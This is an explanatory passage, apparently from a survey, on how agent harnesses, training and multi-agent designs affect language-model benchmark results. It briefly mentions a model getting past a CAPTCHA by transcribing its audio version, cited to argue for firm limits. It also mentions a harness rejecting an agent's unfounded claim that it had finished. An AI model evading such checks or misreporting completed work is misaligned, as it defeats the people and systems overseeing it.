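Kim and colleagues applied this test to harnesses produced by Meta-Harness, the automated search that uses a coding agent. One of their datasets was LawBench, where the model has to name the criminal charges in a case. Each agent attempted 100 test cases 64 times each.

| Model and harness | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, original harness | 18.9% | 53% |
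| GPT-OSS-20B, optimised harness | 44.0% | 56% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, original harness | 28.0% | 60% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, optimised harness | 38.7% | 59% |

With an optimised harness, the 20B model started 16 points ahead of the 120B model in the original harness. That lead was gone by about the 11th attempt, and the 20B model ended at 56%, against 60% for the 120B model. Its gain over its own original harness shrank from 25 points to 3. Optimising a harness for the 120B model raised its single-attempt score by nearly 11 points, but over 64 attempts it solved one case fewer than with the original harness.

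With the original harness, the 20B model solved 53 cases at least once. With the new one, it solved 49 of those and 7 others. The 49 cases account for 21 of the 25 points gained on a single attempt, so most of the improvement came from more frequent success on cases the model could already solve.

The net gain of three cases could easily be chance. If a change of harness were equally likely to gain or lose a case, 11 changes would split at least as unevenly as 7 to 4 more than half the time. But the seven new cases contributed 4.64 points to pass@1, so the agent solved them on about 66% of attempts on average. It had previously failed all 64 attempts at each, so luck can't explain all seven. On a chemistry dataset, the agent also solved seven new tasks with the new harness, but on fewer than 3% of attempts. It might well have solved those with the original harness, given a few more tries.

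The 4-point gap to the 120B model is also small for a test of 100 cases. Stronger evidence is that the optimised 20B model finished below the 120B model on all three text datasets, and that harnesses from three separate searches all fell short of the 120B model at 64 attempts.

Pass@64 also depends on how much the attempts differ. The original harness shows the model a new selection of worked examples on each attempt, while the optimised one builds a memory from the examples and looks up relevant ones. Kim and colleagues normally rebuilt this memory for each attempt. When they used the same copy for every attempt, the LawBench score on a single attempt (pass@1) hardly changed, but pass@64 fell from 56% to 53%, level with the original harness. If an engineer plans to retry failed tasks, a harness that varies its prompts may therefore be more useful than its pass@1 score suggests.

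On the three datasets not used in the search, the optimised harness scored 6 to 11 points lower than the original at 64 attempts. On two of them it scored slightly higher with one attempt, but that advantage was gone by the second.

### The hard tasks

HotpotQA and AppWorld let an agent gather information as it works. Over the full HotpotQA benchmark, optimised harnesses raised Qwen3-8B's single-attempt score above Qwen3-32B's. Over all of AppWorld, they brought GPT-OSS-120B at medium reasoning close to its score at high reasoning. Qwen3-32B and the high-reasoning GPT-OSS-120B both used the original harness, and on the hard tasks none of the selected harnesses beat them at any number of attempts.

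| Hard tasks solved at least once in 128 attempts | Original harness | Two optimised harnesses | Stronger reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 70.7% | 70.7% and 73.2% | 78.0% |
| AppWorld | 82.5% | 88.9% and 92.1% | 92.1% |

The AppWorld results do show that more tasks became solvable than with the original harness. The reported percentages correspond to 52 of 63 tasks before optimisation, and 56 and 58 afterwards. However, letting the model reason more also raised the total to 58 without a new harness. On HotpotQA, the new harnesses made success more frequent but made almost no additional hard questions solvable.

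Kim and colleagues checked whether the search had picked the wrong HotpotQA harness. They tested all 40 candidates from one search, and all scored below the 32B model on the hard questions. They then ran another search with a larger share of hard questions. This raised the single-attempt score on hard questions from 56.9% to 59.3%, almost equal to the 32B model's 59.5%, but pass@128 stayed at 73.2%.

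These percentages are consistent with a set of only 41 hard questions, in which case the remaining gap is two questions. All 40 candidates answered the same questions, so their results aren't independent confirmations. The results are stronger evidence that the search failed to expand coverage on this set than that no harness could expand it.

Another pairing did better on HotpotQA as a whole. GPT-OSS-20B in an optimised harness solved 89.0% of all questions at least once in 128 attempts, while GPT-OSS-120B in the original harness solved 85.3%. A company deciding between a better harness and a stronger model should compare them on the jobs that currently fail, because an option can do well on average and still fall short on those jobs.

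### An article that no search had found

One HotpotQA question shows how a harness can make a task solvable. To answer it, the agent had to find out who produced the film *Blow Out*, a fact given in an article about George Litto. The original harness made two searches, but the second only restated the question. In 128 attempts, the harness never retrieved the article, and the agent reported that its sources did not mention the producer.

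The optimised harness used what the first search had found to write the second query. It retrieved the article in 125 of 128 attempts, and the agent answered correctly in 122. The chance of success on one attempt is roughly

P(correct) = P(article retrieved) × P(correct answer, given the article).

The new query raised the first factor from about zero to 98%. The second was also about 98%, assuming that every correct answer came from an attempt that retrieved the article. More attempts with the original harness could not have helped much, because the model never received the evidence. The new query therefore gave the agent a new ability, although the model may have been able to use the article all along.

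How a harness helps depends on whether the model can act and see the results. In a classification task such as LawBench, the case is already in the prompt, and a harness mainly changes the examples and instructions around it. When an agent can search or run programs, each action changes what the model sees next. Zhai and colleagues give the example of finding the nationality of a film's director. The second search needs the director's name, which comes from the first, so repeating one search can't replace running two in sequence.

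The invoice agent has the same weakness if its harness can look up orders only by number. It will fail on every invoice that lacks an order number, however often it retries. A tool that searches by supplier and date would make those cases solvable.

Extra retrievals don't help by themselves. Kim and colleagues ran three optimisation searches in which the HotpotQA harness could make 12 retrievals and 12 model calls, instead of 2 and 4. Average pass@128 was 87.2% with the higher limits and 87.8% with the lower ones. For the *Blow Out* question, two retrievals were enough once the second query was right.

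Adding a tool can also make new tasks solvable. Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, prove this with an idealised function that returns a random string of m bits for each input. A model without access to the function has a 2⁻ᵐ chance of guessing the string. At 256 bits, no practical number of retries would help, but a tool returns the answer in one call. The paper also covers tasks that a model could do in text, but only at great length. A short program can check ten million numbers with a few dozen tokens of code, while writing out each check would overflow any context window.

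The ARC-AGI-3 games that Wang and colleagues tested offer a less artificial example. On a game called tr87, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 11.8 with a fixed harness and 100 when it could write its own tools and skills. No other configuration of that model scored above 12. The self-written tools and skills seem to have made a new task solvable, but Wang and colleagues did not measure how often the fixed harness would succeed over many separate attempts.

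### Finding a path through a graph

*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) gives a mathematical reason why a simple loop can add so much. Its example is a directed graph, like a map of towns joined by one-way roads, and the task is to decide whether a traveller can get from town s to town t.

The model in this example answers only one kind of question: whether a road leads directly from one given town to another. The harness turns those answers into a search:

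1. It marks s as visited and puts it on a list of towns to explore.
2. For each town on the list, it asks the model about roads to every town it has not yet visited.
3. It marks the towns it has reached as visited, and they become the new list.
4. When no new towns remain, it answers yes if it has visited t and no otherwise.

With N towns, this takes at most N² calls. For 1,000 towns, that is at most a million calls, and the harness needs only about 3,000 bits to record which towns it has visited and which to explore next.

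The theorem compares this agent with a model that receives the whole map and must answer by itself. Gai and colleagues use complexity classes, which group problems by the resources needed to solve them, to describe what each can compute.

| Class | In plain words | Role in the theorem |
|---|---|---|
| AC⁰ | Problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers of AND, OR and NOT gates, however long the input | Looking up one road |
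| TC⁰ | The same, with added gates that take a majority vote | An upper limit on a model with a fixed number of layers |
| NL | Problems that a machine can solve with very little memory if it may guess each step and needs only one sequence of guesses to work | Deciding whether a path exists |
| P | Problems that an ordinary algorithm can solve in a time that grows as a fixed power of the input's length | The harness's search |

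"Very little memory" means an amount proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. That is enough to remember the current town and count the steps, but not to list every town visited. The circuits may have more gates for longer inputs, as long as the number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length.

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) explains why researchers compare language models with such circuits. A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, processes its input in parallel through a fixed number of layers. A longer map gives each layer more to process but adds no layers, while the path to trace can keep getting longer.

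Path-finding is one of the hardest problems in NL, in the sense that if TC⁰ circuits could solve it, they could solve every problem in NL. Most researchers believe TC⁰ circuits can't do this, though nobody has proved it. If the researchers are right, no model with a fixed number of layers can answer correctly for every map in a single pass.

Gai and colleagues show that a very short chain of thought, the intermediate text a model writes before its answer, doesn't remove this limit. They allow a number of tokens proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. For a road table of 1,000 towns, which has a million entries, that is about 20 tokens times a fixed constant. If each of 20 tokens could take two values, there would be about a million possible chains, and a circuit could check them all in parallel with only two extra layers. A larger vocabulary gives more chains, but their number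 grows only as a fixed power of the input's length, so the model remains within TC⁰.

Pass@k measures a different kind of expansion. A model that guesses yes or no at random has a 75% chance of being right at least once in two attempts, whereas the theorem requires a correct answer for every map. The theorem also compares a search loop with no loop. Products such as Claude Code and Codex already work in loops and keep records between calls, so the theorem better explains why an agent needs a harness than why one modern harness beats another.

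### Mathematics with 85 calls

Gai and colleagues also tested whether a model could learn to do the harness's work by itself. They gave Qwen3-1.7B competition mathematics problems in a harness called Branching, which arranges model calls in a tree. The calls at the bottom each attempt the problem independently. Each call above them reads several solutions and writes a new one, until a single solution remains. The largest tree had 85 calls, with 64 at the bottom and then layers of 16, 4 and 1 to combine the solutions.

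This agent solved 43.6% of the problems, compared with about 31% for the model on a single attempt. The researchers then trained a copy of the model, the student, on written records of successful runs to produce the whole process in one pass. The student levelled off at about 36%. Training more of its weights added only 2.2 points, but a student with 4 billion parameters solved more problems than the original model did with the harness.

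The larger student's success is consistent with the idea that the smaller one lacked capacity. However, a 4-billion-parameter model probably solves more of these problems to begin with, so its success doesn't prove that it learned the harness's method. The experiment also doesn't establish that the harness made new problems solvable. A model that solves 31% of problems on one attempt could easily solve more than 43.6% at least once in 64 attempts, and Branching may mainly turn those occasional successes into final answers.

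Gai and colleagues had more control in smaller experiments, where they trained tiny models from scratch to match brackets and solve a box-pushing puzzle, then put them in harnesses that could search or backtrack. Students of the same size performed well below the harnesses, even with more training data, longer training or different record formats. Larger students narrowed the gap, and some overtook the harness. A much simpler harness only deleted a few tokens after an error and tried again. A student of the original size could match it, but not on bracket sequences that differed from the main training data.

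### Models that reason at length

The theorem doesn't apply to models that write long chains of thought, as leading models often do. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how a model's power grows with the number of intermediate steps. A number proportional to the logarithm of the input's length adds little, but a number proportional to the square of the length is enough to decide whether a path exists. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of the length, the model can solve exactly the problems in P.

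Later papers prove that fewer steps are enough. *Chain-of-Thought Shows the Path to a Tree* (2026) proves that a two-layer transformer can explore a graph, such as a map of towns and roads, in a number of steps proportional to the number of towns plus the number of roads. For 1,000 towns and 5,000 roads, that means thousands of steps. If the number of steps were the square of the input's length, it would be at least 25 million, because the input lists all 5,000 roads. In *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (2026), Li, Svete and colleagues prove that long chains of thought can carry out any ordinary algorithm with little extra work.

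In principle, a model that reasons at length can therefore run the same search in its own text. These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that a particular trained model has them. The model also has to get thousands of written steps right, while a harness can keep the list of visited towns in ordinary code.

Gai and colleagues tested the effect of longer reasoning on small models that had to simplify arithmetic expressions that took 20 steps to solve. Each model learned to write only a certain number of those steps before answering. Models that wrote few steps did much worse alone than in a harness that sampled 16 candidates for each step and checked them against the correct step. Models that wrote 19 or 20 steps did as well without the harness as with it.

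A large harness can still help a model that already reasons at length. Gai and colleagues ran QED-Nano, a 4-billion-parameter model trained to write olympiad proofs, in Branching on 300 problems of medium difficulty. Trees with five to seven calls did not clearly improve on a single call, but a tree with 40 calls did. The full record of that tree came to about 1.4 million tokens per problem, more than five times the model's context window of 262,000. The harness could use that much text because it divided the work among 40 calls, each with its own context window.

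## Do harness gains survive when the model improves?

In software repair, the gap between harnesses seems to have narrowed as models improved. Guo and colleagues credit SWE-agent, released in 2024, with first showing that a better interface could raise a model's score without changing the model. SWE-agent gave the model commands built for navigating a project, editing files and testing the result. Agentless followed fixed steps to locate the fault, write a repair and validate it. Reported scores for GPT-4o on SWE-bench Verified ranged from 23.2% to 38.8%, depending on the harness.

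Reported scores for Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 ranged from 73.2% to 77.6%, with mini-SWE-agent, which has a single tool and about 100 lines of code, near the top. The range seems to have shrunk from 15.6 points to 4.4, but the later figures mix two models and several sources, and they leave out mini-SWE-agent's 67.6% with Opus 4.

*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a fairer comparison. It uses public leaderboard results to calculate how many more points other harnesses scored than mini-SWE-agent with the same model. One of these harnesses appears on the leaderboard as "Tools".

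| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent's score | 52.8% | 64.9% | 67.6% |
| Added by SWE-agent | 9.6 | 4.1 | – |
| Added by OpenHands | 13.6 | 5.5 | – |
| Added by Tools | 10.4 | 7.5 | 5.6 |

The gains shrank partly because a better model leaves fewer failures to fix. OpenHands's gain equalled 29% of mini-SWE-agent's failures with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only 16% with Claude Sonnet 4. Tools kept most of its advantage by this measure, with a share of 22% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 21% with Sonnet 4 and 17% with Opus 4.

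Hu and colleagues also ran their own test on 300 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent fell from about 6 points with Qwen3-Max to 2.7 with the stronger Qwen3.7-Max. If reruns flip 13% of outcomes, the change in the lead has a standard deviation of about 3 points, so this fall could be due to chance. Among DeepSeek's models, OpenCode helped the weakest little, possibly because a very weak model can't use an elaborate harness. It helped the middle models more, but added only 0.6 points for the strongest.

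METR compared its own harnesses with Claude Code and Codex in 2026, and the vendors' products did not give significantly longer time horizons. The margins of error on time horizons are wide, so METR could have missed a moderate gain. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) tested a simple single-agent loop with an interface fitted to each model family. Within the margin of error, this harness matched or beat the developers' published scores in 61 of 66 cases. A simple harness can evidently be enough for coding benchmarks if its tools suit the model.

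### The parts a stronger model can do without

Comparisons of whole harnesses can't show which parts have stopped helping. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a small harness and changed its parts separately. They tested it with three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3 and one Mistral model. The table shows how many points each part added on SWE-bench Verified.

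| Part of the harness | Nemotron 30B | Nemotron 120B | Nemotron 550B | Mistral 128B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A written plan that the model keeps up to date | +11.6 | −2.6 | −2.0 | −0.4 |
| File and search tools besides the command line | +15.0 | +1.6 | −3.6 | +23.2 |
| Context management, 128,000-token window | +0.4 | +3.8 | +6.0 | +1.2 |
| Context management, 32,000-token window | +11.8 | +30.8 | +49.2 | +51.2 |

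The plan helped only the smallest model get as far as editing a file. Without the plan, 69% of that model's runs ended before it edited any file, compared with 28% with it. The 550B model and Mistral didn't need a plan to get that far, but having one cut their costs by about 30%, largely because they repeated fewer checks after an edit.

The extra tools also mattered most to the smallest Nemotron, partly because it kept trying to call them after Fan and colleagues removed them. On Terminal-Bench, 66% of its runs with only a command line ended after such calls. The 550B model did better with the command line alone, at about half the cost. But Mistral, whose overall score was similar, lost 23 points on SWE-bench Verified without the extra tools and gained 7 on Terminal-Bench. The tools a model needs therefore depend on its habits from training and the kind of task, as well as its strength.

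By contrast, context management helped the largest Nemotron model more than the smallest. With the large window, the 550B model's median run lasted more than 70 turns, while the 30B model's lasted about 40. A capable model that keeps working productively loses more when its context window fills up. Larger windows reduce the need for context management, but longer jobs increase it again.

The trend can also reverse for some kinds of task. On ProgramBench, where an agent rebuilds a program by studying how the original behaves, Hu and colleagues found that only the latest models consistently benefited from OpenCode. Qwen3.7-Max scored 42.9% in mini-SWE-agent, 51.7% in OpenCode and 52.3% in Claude Code.

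Hu and colleagues' trajectories suggest that NanoHarness, their modular extension of mini-SWE-agent, helped by changing how the model examined the programs it was rebuilding. When Qwen3.7-Max rebuilt `jq`, a program for processing data, in mini-SWE-agent, it ran the original 133 times but missed much of its core behaviour, and its copy passed 25% of the tests. In NanoHarness, it ran the original 43 times and its copy passed 68%. When it rebuilt a calendar program in mini-SWE-agent, it ran the original only three times before it began writing code. In NanoHarness, it did so 45 times, and the score rose from 62% to 75%. Hu and colleagues turned off the models' reasoning in all these experiments, which may have made outside guidance more useful than usual.

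Their context compression lowered ProgramBench scores by 4 to 5 points, which seems to conflict with Fan's results. But without compression, Qwen's prompts averaged only about 38,000 tokens, so most of the history would have fitted anyway. Compression removed details the agent could still have used.

### Do weaker models gain more from a harness?

Very small models can gain a great deal from a better harness. *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) describes a harness for models that run on an ordinary laptop. With a Gemma model of about 2 billion parameters, this harness scored 0.821 out of 1, while the best of three rival harnesses scored 0.271. In 53 of the rivals' 54 runs, the agent stopped within two minutes, although it had at least an hour and a half.

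Mingbird runs its own checks on the agent's files and, if they fail, rejects the agent's claim that it has finished. Turning off five of its six interventions at this stage lowered the score by 0.152 on 18 new tasks (95% interval 0.064 to 0.246). Putting the same instructions in the prompt did not make up the difference, so for models this small the harness has to enforce the check.

Wang and Huang's averages imply that Mingbird's advantage was much smaller with larger models. Mingbird led the best rival by 0.55 with the 2B model, but by at most about 0.16 on average across the 4B, 12B and 35B models. The rivals were at a disadvantage because their developers had designed them for large models and Unix systems, and the tests ran on Windows.

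The pattern also appears in *LongHarness Bench* (2026), which tests reasoning over long texts. Qwen3.8-27B went from 0% without a harness to 38.5% with its best one, while GPT-5.6 Sol went from 60% to 68%. Sol's scores changed much more on individual tasks. With mini-SWE-agent, its score rose from 44% to 100% on finding unusual memos but fell from 58% to 42% on a constraint-solving task.

In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 general office and programming tasks. Models with higher average scores varied less between harnesses, with a rank correlation of −0.76, but this is partly built in, because a very low score in one harness both lowers a model's average and widens its spread. For example, Qwen3.8-27B scored 65.1 in OpenCode but 25.9 in Goose, where it repeatedly called a file-reading tool that Goose doesn't have. The rank correlation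 between a model's best score and the gap between its best and worst harness is only between −0.3 and −0.4, which could easily be chance with ten models.

A strong model can also finish different numbers of tasks in different harnesses even when its average scores are similar. On Harness-Bench, which gives partial credit, GPT-5.6 Sol's average stayed between 66 and 73, but its share of fully completed tasks ranged from 23% in Claude Code to 32% in Hermes. Harness-Bench ran each pairing of model and harness once. If reruns flip 13% of outcomes, chance alone would produce a range of about 4 points across seven equally good harnesses, so the 9-point range probably reflects some real differences.

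In other comparisons, weaker models did not consistently gain more. In the Self-Harness experiments, the weakest of the three models gained most on two benchmarks, but GLM-5 gained most on AppWorld. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) compared two harnesses on accounting tasks and found an average difference of only 1.2 points across eight models. Grok-4.5 scored 7.5 points higher in one harness than in the other, which was the only statistically significant difference. The strongest models' scores differed by less than 3 points in either direction.

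### How training fits a model to a harness

In *Polar*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show how a model learns a particular harness. They place a program between an unmodified harness and the model to record every prompt and reply. The model attempts each software repair 16 times, and tests determine which attempts succeed. Training then makes the replies from the successful attempts more likely. The model learns which repairs work, along with the harness's tool names, message formats and way of submitting results.

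Xu and colleagues trained separate copies of Qwen3.5-4B in four harnesses, using 293 tasks, and tested each copy on SWE-bench Verified in the harness it was trained in.

| Harness | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 3.8% | 26.4% | 22.6 |
| Claude Code | 29.8% | 34.6% | 4.8 |
| Qwen Code | 34.6% | 35.2% | 0.6 |
| PI | 34.2% | 40.4% | 6.2 |

The large gain in Codex probably came from learning an unfamiliar interface. Even after training, the copy trained in Codex scored lower than the original model did in any of the other three harnesses, so switching harnesses would have improved the agent more than training for Codex did. Qwen Code comes from the model's own developer, so the model had little left to learn about the interface, and its gain of three tasks there could be due to chance.

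Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, tested how well models fine-tuned by other teams worked in four harnesses. One model, from Nebius, had been fine-tuned on recorded OpenHands runs. Its results on SWE-bench Verified show the source of the 29-point loss that Liu and Han cite.

| | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B before fine-tuning | 25.2% | 26.8% | 27.6% | 14.0% |
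| The Nebius version | 49.7% | 46.0% | 35.8% | 20.4% |
| Gain | 24.5 | 19.2 | 8.2 | 6.4 |

The original model also loses 11 points when moved from OpenHands to mini-SWE-agent, so about 18 of the 29 points the fine-tuned version loses are training gains that didn't carry over. Still, the fine-tuned version beats the original in all four harnesses.

SWE-Lego, another model in the study that was fine-tuned on OpenHands runs, lost more than 29 points when it moved to OpenCode. Its score fell 44 points, from 52.6% to 8.4%. OpenCode couldn't read the format of the model's tool calls, so most runs contained no usable action. A small program that translated between the formats might recover much of that loss without retraining.

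Thangarajah and colleagues attribute much of the remaining problem to how agents plan, such as when they stop exploring and start editing. They fine-tuned a model on 576 successful Claude Code runs that included plans. Without a separate planning step at test time, the model gained 10 points in Claude Code, 3.8 in mini-SWE-agent and 1.6 in OpenCode. They conclude that the skill transfers, but the gains were much smaller outside Claude Code, the harness used in training.

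Fine-tuning a model for one harness can even damage an ability it already had. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) tested how well two models fine-tuned for SWE-agent could fill in missing code. Inside SWE-agent, the fine-tuned 7B model scored 24.5%, up from zero for the original. Without a harness, it scored 5.9%, down from 52.9%. The 32B model kept its ability, scoring 66.6% without a harness compared with the original's 64.1%. Larger models may have more room to learn a harness without forgetting other skills, though a comparison of only two sizes is weak evidence.

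Training a model in several harnesses can reduce its dependence on any one of them. In *OpenForgeRL* (2026), a model trained only in ZeroClaw gained 13.5 points there, 3.3 in OpenClaw and 4.6 in Codex. Training in all three raised the gains to 16.0, 9.5 and 20.3 points. In *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the developers of the MiMo language models say they built many small harnesses for training because the parts of commercial ones are too tightly connected to vary separately. But varied training doesn't guarantee success in every harness. Thangarajah and colleagues tested a model that had learned from many formats, and it scored about 50% in both OpenHands and Claude Code but only 15.6% in mini-SWE-agent.

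The fit between model and harness also complicates the usual experiment of swapping the harness while the model stays fixed. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) separates a score into two parts:

score = the best result the harness allows − the loss from the model's poor fit with it

Suppose a new harness raises the best possible result by 1 point but increases the loss from poor fit by 10. A fixed model's score then falls by 9 points. If training removes the extra loss, the score ends up 1 point higher than with the old harness. In the paper's example, the new harness let a web agent make several clicks in one action. The fixed model did worse with this harness, but after further training it did better than a model that had continued training with single clicks.

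### Will better models make harnesses unnecessary?

One side of this dispute points out that much harness code compensates for things models used to do badly. A reminder to plan helps only while the model fails to plan without it. Developers can also train the missing habit into the model, which Guo and colleagues call internalisation. *Harness-S* (2026) does this by using modified harnesses to find ways past the model's failures, then training the model to succeed in the original harness. The trained model still outperformed the alternatives in Claude Code and OpenClaw, though it scored lower there than in the original harness.

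Harness code can become a burden once a model has learned the habit that the code was meant to enforce. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 no longer needed Anthropic's fresh sessions. *JoMoHa* (2026) describes a household game that a later version of a model finished in 14 turns without its learned harness. With an older harness, that version hit the 50-turn limit because the harness failed to register that an object was already clean.

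A harness built for one model can help or hurt another, so it needs testing again with each new model. *Reinforcement Building* (2026) tested a harness that an automated search had built for a 30B model. It lowered GPT-OSS-120B's success rate on security tasks by 12.2 points and raised Gemma-4-31B's by 24.5 points. A harness built for Gemma raised Gemma's success rate more, by 32.2 points. In *HarnessCompass* (2026), an unmodified harness developed with GPT-5.4 raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 70.0% to 73.8%.

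Training a model and harness together can make the model worse at working without the harness. In JoMoHa, the model's success rate without the learned harness fell from 82.5% to 48.0% after further joint training.

The opposing view is that some functions have to stay outside the model however capable it becomes. A model can't tell from its own text whether the mail server accepted a message or whether a silent command is still running, so something else has to report back. A record of finished work also has to survive a crash that ends the model's session. The company decides who may write to a supplier, however skilled the model is. Greater skill can make firm limits more important, as when GPT-6 Astra got past a CAPTCHA by transcribing its audio version.

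Gundlach and colleagues consider whether future models will build whatever tools they need on the spot, but speculate that harnesses are more likely to stay as important as they are now or become more so. Even a model that writes its own tools needs a program to run them and return the results. That program could be very small, so this need justifies keeping some harness, but not necessarily one as large as today's.

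Each side's best evidence concerns different parts of the harness. Fan's results support removing planning aids and extra tools for some strong models, but keeping context management for long runs. The hanging GIMP command shows why time limits are useful. Coding benchmarks provide little evidence about permissions, because their agents usually work on disposable copies where a forbidden action harms nobody. Two harnesses with equal scores could therefore allow very different amounts of damage in a real company.

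When the company behind the invoice agent adopts a better model, it could remove planning instructions and reminders one at a time, rerun a set of past invoices after each removal, and restore any whose removal made the results worse. That test isn't enough to justify removing the clerk's approval of emails, because the past invoices may not include a case where the agent would write something harmful.

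## Does adding more agents make a workflow more reliable?

A harness can also divide a job among several agents, each with its own instructions, tools and context window. For invoice 4471, one agent could read the invoice, another could query the purchasing database and a third could write the email. Each agent then has less to read, but it depends on the others to pass on anything else it needs in messages or shared files. Each of the four common designs removes some errors and adds others.

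| Design | Error it can remove | Error it can add |
|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts, with a vote or test to select one | Slips that vary from attempt to attempt | The same mistake in most attempts wins the vote |
| A coordinator that assigns parts of the job to workers | Gaps in a job too wide for one agent | Details lost in the instructions, or two workers doing the same part |
| A fixed chain of specialists | Confusion from too many tools and instructions | A guess early in the chain becomes a fact later on |
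| A worker with a reviewer | Mistakes the reviewer can see | Rejection of good work, or approval of bad work |

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* used the first design, with votes on each move. Independent attempts at the invoice job would have to stop before sending the email, or the supplier would get several emails.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives examples of how using several agents to estimate probabilities added errors. In one case, agents that criticised each other's work suppressed a correct minority view. In another, a fixed chain of agents produced a confident estimate because later agents never checked whether earlier ones had found any real evidence.

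### How early teams failed

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examines 1,642 trajectories from seven multi-agent systems, most of them running GPT-4o or models from the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It sorts the failures into 14 kinds, in three groups.

| Group | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System design | About 44% | Repeating a finished step, not recognising when to stop |
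| Misalignment between agents | About 32% | Ignoring another agent's message, drifting off the task |
| Verification | About 24% | Stopping too early, approving faulty work |

Not all of these failures come from teamwork, since a single agent can also repeat steps or stop too early. The shares don't show how often a single agent would have done so on the same tasks. Two redesigns raised success by 9.4 and 15.6 percentage points, so the models' own limits don't explain every failure. Newer models may fail in different proportions. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) has a more recent list of failures, but it covers only runs that ended in a wrong answer, so it can't show how often successful teams have the same problems.

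### Which jobs suit a team

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team. It tested 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Runs averaged about 4,800 reasoning tokens under every design, so the teams had no larger budget than the single agents. These are the average scores for a single agent and two of the team designs.

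| Tasks | One agent | Independent agents | Coordinator with workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | About 55% | 63.1% |
| Web research | 31.8% | About 21% | 31.9% |
| Everyday office tasks | 62.9% | About 56% | 62.1% |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | 44.4% | 50.6% |
| Command-line jobs (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | 17.0% | 28.2% |

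The financial tasks were easy to divide. One worker could read the news, another could read the company's filings, and a third could examine its operations, while the coordinator combined their findings. In Minecraft, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and crafted the object. The team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, though every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third agent did necessary work.

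Coordination also used up the token budget. A single agent took about 7 turns per run and a coordinator's team about 28, so the same 4,800 tokens left roughly 670 tokens of reasoning per turn for the single agent and 170 for the team. By this logic, a team suits a month-end batch of 300 invoices that don't depend on one another, while a single agent suits invoice 4471, where each round needs the result of the previous one.

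The scores for independent agents are weak evidence of how well independent attempts work when the harness chooses among them. In this study, the harness joined the agents' outputs without comparing them, so it could not discard a wrong one.

Kim and colleagues also measured how errors spread. Debating agents message each other directly, without a coordinator. The hybrid design has a coordinator, but workers also send some messages directly to each other.

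| Design | Omitted earlier information | Coordination failures | Error amplification in the trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 15.8% to 25.2% | – | 1.0 |
| Independent agents | 24.1% | 0% | 17.2 |
| Debating agents | 11.2% | 3.2% | 7.8 |
| Coordinator with workers | 8.3% | 1.8% | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | Not reported | 12.4% | 5.1 |

A coordinator seems to help keep track of information, while extra channels between workers create more misunderstandings. The last column estimates the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in each trajectory. The 17.2 for independent agents is hard to interpret, since they don't coordinate. It doesn't mean they gave 17 times as many wrong answers, which would be impossible when a single agent already fails about half the tasks. The teams' task failure rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's.

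The study proposes a rule of thumb that teams stop helping once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks. The evidence for this cut-off is weak. The statistical term behind it was no longer significant (p = 0.105) when the analysis allowed for similarities between results from the same benchmark. On software repair and command-line jobs, each combination was tested on only 20 tasks, so its score has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. The coordinator also lowered scores on Terminal-Bench, even though the single agent solved well below 45% of the tasks there.

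### Newer models and equal budgets

*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) tested the 45% rule on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench that adds telephone support. In the team it tested, a coordinator talked to the customer, a second agent used the database, and a third advised on company policy. The team could write up to about four times as many tokens as the single agent needed for most conversations.

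The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of 13 valid pairings of model and subject area, and tied in the other. In the main analysis, it scored an average of 28 points lower. In two pairings the single agent solved only about a third of the tasks, so under the rule, a team should have helped, but the team scored 13 and 22 points lower. The team ran out of tokens in 666 of 1,950 conversations. Wrong changes to the database, the errors the design was supposed to prevent, fell only from 55 to 43, which could be chance.

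This team's coordinator never saw the definitions of the database tools, and some of its orders named tools that didn't exist. The database agent carried out only about a quarter of the coordinator's orders for changes exactly as written. When Yang and Shi gave the coordinator the definitions in a small trial, the agent carried out 13 out of 18 exactly, but they did not repeat the main experiment with this change. The results therefore count against this particular team more than against coordinators in general. The models were also fairly small, such as GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash.

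Other studies with equal budgets mostly found no advantage for teams:

- *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gave single agents and five team designs the same number of thinking tokens. The single agent did at least as well unless something had damaged its ability to use its context.
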